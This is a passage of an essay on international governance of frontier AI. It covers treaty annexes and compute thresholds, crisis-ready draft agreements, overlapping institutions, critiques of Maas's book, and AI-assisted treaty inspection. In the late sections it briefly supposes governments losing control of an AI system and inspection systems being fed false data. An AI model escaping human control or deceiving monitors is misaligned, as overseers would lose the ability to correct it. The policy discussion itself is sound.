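The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with lists of chemicals for inspectors. An AI treaty could likewise impose a general duty to prevent specified harms, use compute to decide who must report, and use tests to decide what else they must do. An efficient model below the compute threshold would still come under the general duty, but inspectors might well overlook it, as they could overlook Novichok nerve agents before the lists included them in 2020.

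### Quick annexes and an expert alarm

Governments will need to change any such number often. They could put the lasting duties in a short treaty and the thresholds and test methods in a technical annex amended by tacit acceptance, as in shipping. The wait before an amendment takes effect matters. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 32-fold in the eighteen months that a shipping amendment needs after adoption, about threefold in the six months that the ozone treaty allows, and less than twofold in the three months that ICAO allows.

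Copying the shipping rules exactly would cause problems. If an AI treaty counted computing power where shipping counts tonnage, the United States could probably block anything by itself. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which the country hosted most of the world's AI supercomputers. Shipping can also let objectors opt out because foreign ports apply the rules to every ship, but a company can train a model without passing through any similar foreign checkpoint. The nearest substitute would be for members to keep non-members' models off their markets, which would be expensive if those models were the best available.

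The emissions dispute at the IMO also shows that the drafters should specify exactly what the annex can contain. A fast procedure is reasonable for lowering a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, but not for adding a power to halt training. Governments would probably refuse to join a treaty that allowed that.

Someone also has to notice when the annex is out of date. The ozone treaty's panels report on a fixed schedule, but a scientific panel for AI could have the power to trigger a review itself, requiring members to meet within, say, two months and vote on its proposal. The EU's AI Act has a modest version of this, in which independent experts can alert the European Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model, including one below the compute threshold. The Commission may then investigate, and it can also change the threshold without new legislation.

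The EU can do this because its members have already given the Commission such powers. If a UN panel could trigger action, governments would fight over its seats much harder than they did over the present Panel's, and they would also want to edit its reports. Letting the panel put subjects on the agenda while leaving every decision to the members could limit the damage. Even then, the panel would need access to unpublished company data, or its warnings would usually come late.

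### Treaties drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, at the London think tank Chatham House, think binding agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible for now. The United States has no reason to accept international limits because it can regulate its own industry if it chooses. China cannot accept inspectors with access to its companies' models and training methods. A crisis might briefly change both countries' positions, so governments should have draft agreements ready.

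The paper recommends that states settle the scope, main duties and language of such drafts in advance, and that existing organisations be ready to carry them out. It proposes modular texts, with parts that governments can select to fit the crisis and amend later. It also recommends agreed "red lines" that would activate emergency procedures, and a formal crisis role for the national AI institutes.

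The proposal's precedent is the Kigali Amendment, for which an American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed. The draft saved time at the end, but political negotiations still took seven years, with no crisis to hurry them. Chernobyl is a better example because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, which gave negotiators a starting point the following summer.

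Wilkinson and colleagues also compare three crises. The 2008 financial crash produced lasting rules for banks because the harm was shared, the cause was fairly clear, and regulators already had institutions with authority. The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 strengthened national cyber agencies but did less internationally, where the UN's experts failed to agree on a report six weeks later. Covid-19 was more than urgent enough, but it produced little because governments blamed each other and the World Health Organization was weak.

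An AI crisis could easily divide countries as Covid did. A cyberattack with an American model, or a leak from a Chinese laboratory, would hurt some countries more than others and give each side someone to blame. Rules drafted before a crisis can also become outdated, particularly if they contain a compute threshold, so they would need regular revision. Drafting them is still one of the easiest proposals to carry out, and nobody has to concede anything until the crisis comes.

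### Many overlapping bodies

The Carnegie Endowment expected a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions with none in charge. It saw three advantages. Different bodies can take on different jobs, such as science, standards, sharing benefits and security. Each can have the members who suit its task. And they can make progress without formal treaties, which it thought impossible on many AI issues in the near term. It also warned that overlapping bodies leave gaps and duplicate each other's work, and that a government that dislikes one can set up another.

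This proposal has held up well as a forecast, since the AI bodies of 2026 look much like it. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps rules keep up with technology. The freedom to move between forums saved the chip controls, but it also left the ITU's rules on telephone charges with little effect and is letting China build its own AI organisation.

In his book, Maas also favours many bodies over one. According to Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, he argues that regulators should look at the changes in society that AI makes possible instead of the software itself. Maas divides AI into techniques, the capabilities they produce, the uses people make of them, and the effects on society, and rules can apply at any of these levels. He also expects AI to change international law itself by creating gaps in it, automating parts of it,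 and weakening some regimes. He recommends testing designs for resilience and continuing to adjust them, but does not offer a blueprint.

Chesterman admires much of this but objects that Maas writes "we" more than 400 times, by Chesterman's count, as if a single group could choose the design. Chesterman also finds no mention of an architect in this book about architecture. States control markets, infrastructure and chips, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. These actors have different incentives and no common plan, so Chesterman thinks an institution's design cannot be separated from who has the power to build it.

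Chesterman thinks states do have power, and cites American chip controls as proof. He also notes that such power guarantees little, since the Biden administration's January 2025 controls on the most advanced models lasted only until the next administration declined to enforce them. Maas could fairly reply that he is writing about how to design good institutions, whoever builds them, and that designers who wait for willing governments will have nothing to give them. Rayón-Viña raises much the same objection as Chesterman, asking why anyone who benefits from secrecy or speed would accept limits on either.

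This objection is a fairly good way to tell the proposals apart. A chip agreement relies on power that the United States and its allies already have, so it is the easiest to start but the hardest to get China to accept. An inspection agency needs both governments and companies to give something up. Rules drafted in advance for a crisis need almost no power now, but what becomes of them depends entirely on who has power when the crisis comes.

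### When to act, how firmly and with whom

Chesterman argues that major changes in world order require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima. Early rules can also be badly aimed, as the 10^26 threshold turned out to be within about a year of SB 53. The best argument for acting early is that governments might not get a second chance after losing control of an AI system, and that disasters do not reliably produce cooperation. The ozone treaty, which Chesterman himself cites, shows that governments can act before the worst happens. Reporting duties and emergency contacts seem worth settling early, because they would be useful in any crisis and do little harm if none comes. Limits on training are more likely to need a crisis before governments agree to them.

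Supporters of voluntary rules can point to human rights, where governments began with broad, shallow commitments and made them stricter over decades. That example is less reassuring for frontier AI, where the time available may be a few years. Voluntary rules are quick to change, but they tend to fail when they begin to matter, because a company that restrains itself is at a disadvantage to rivals that do not. Amodei has long argued that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, in what he calls a "race to the top", and he now wants binding legislation as well.

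Hatz notes that the main objection to a small club of advanced states is that it would deepen the division between countries that have the technology and those that do not. The nuclear regime has faced the same complaint for half a century. Countries outside the club would also have less reason to act against companies or criminals who moved there. But most of the chips and frontier developers are in the United States and China, and negotiating with two governments is much quicker than negotiating with 190. It probably makes sense to start with those two and let others join, provided that they get something for joining, but the two have not agreed on any rules for others to join.

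### Could AI speed up the work?

AI could do much of the work. It could draft and translate texts overnight, or compare thousands of pages of declarations with customs records, as inspectors in Iraq had to do by hand. Chesterman notes that Maas's book surveys uses of AI in monitoring arms control, human rights and environmental law. The most ambitious possibility is an AI inspector that would examine a company's confidential training records, report only whether they complied, and then erase what it had seen. This might make inspection possible despite the secrecy that both the United States and China insist on.

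Maas would automate only the parts of international law that nobody disputes, and he warns that monitoring systems could be manipulated with false data. Choosing a model to do the inspecting would also be difficult. Most of the best models come from the companies under inspection, and neither government is likely to trust the other's model. The two governments would therefore have to negotiate how to build or test one together.

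Slow drafting was seldom the main problem. Even if a machine had produced every version of the autonomous weapons mandate in seconds, Russia's delegation would still have had no instructions to accept any version containing the word "negotiate".
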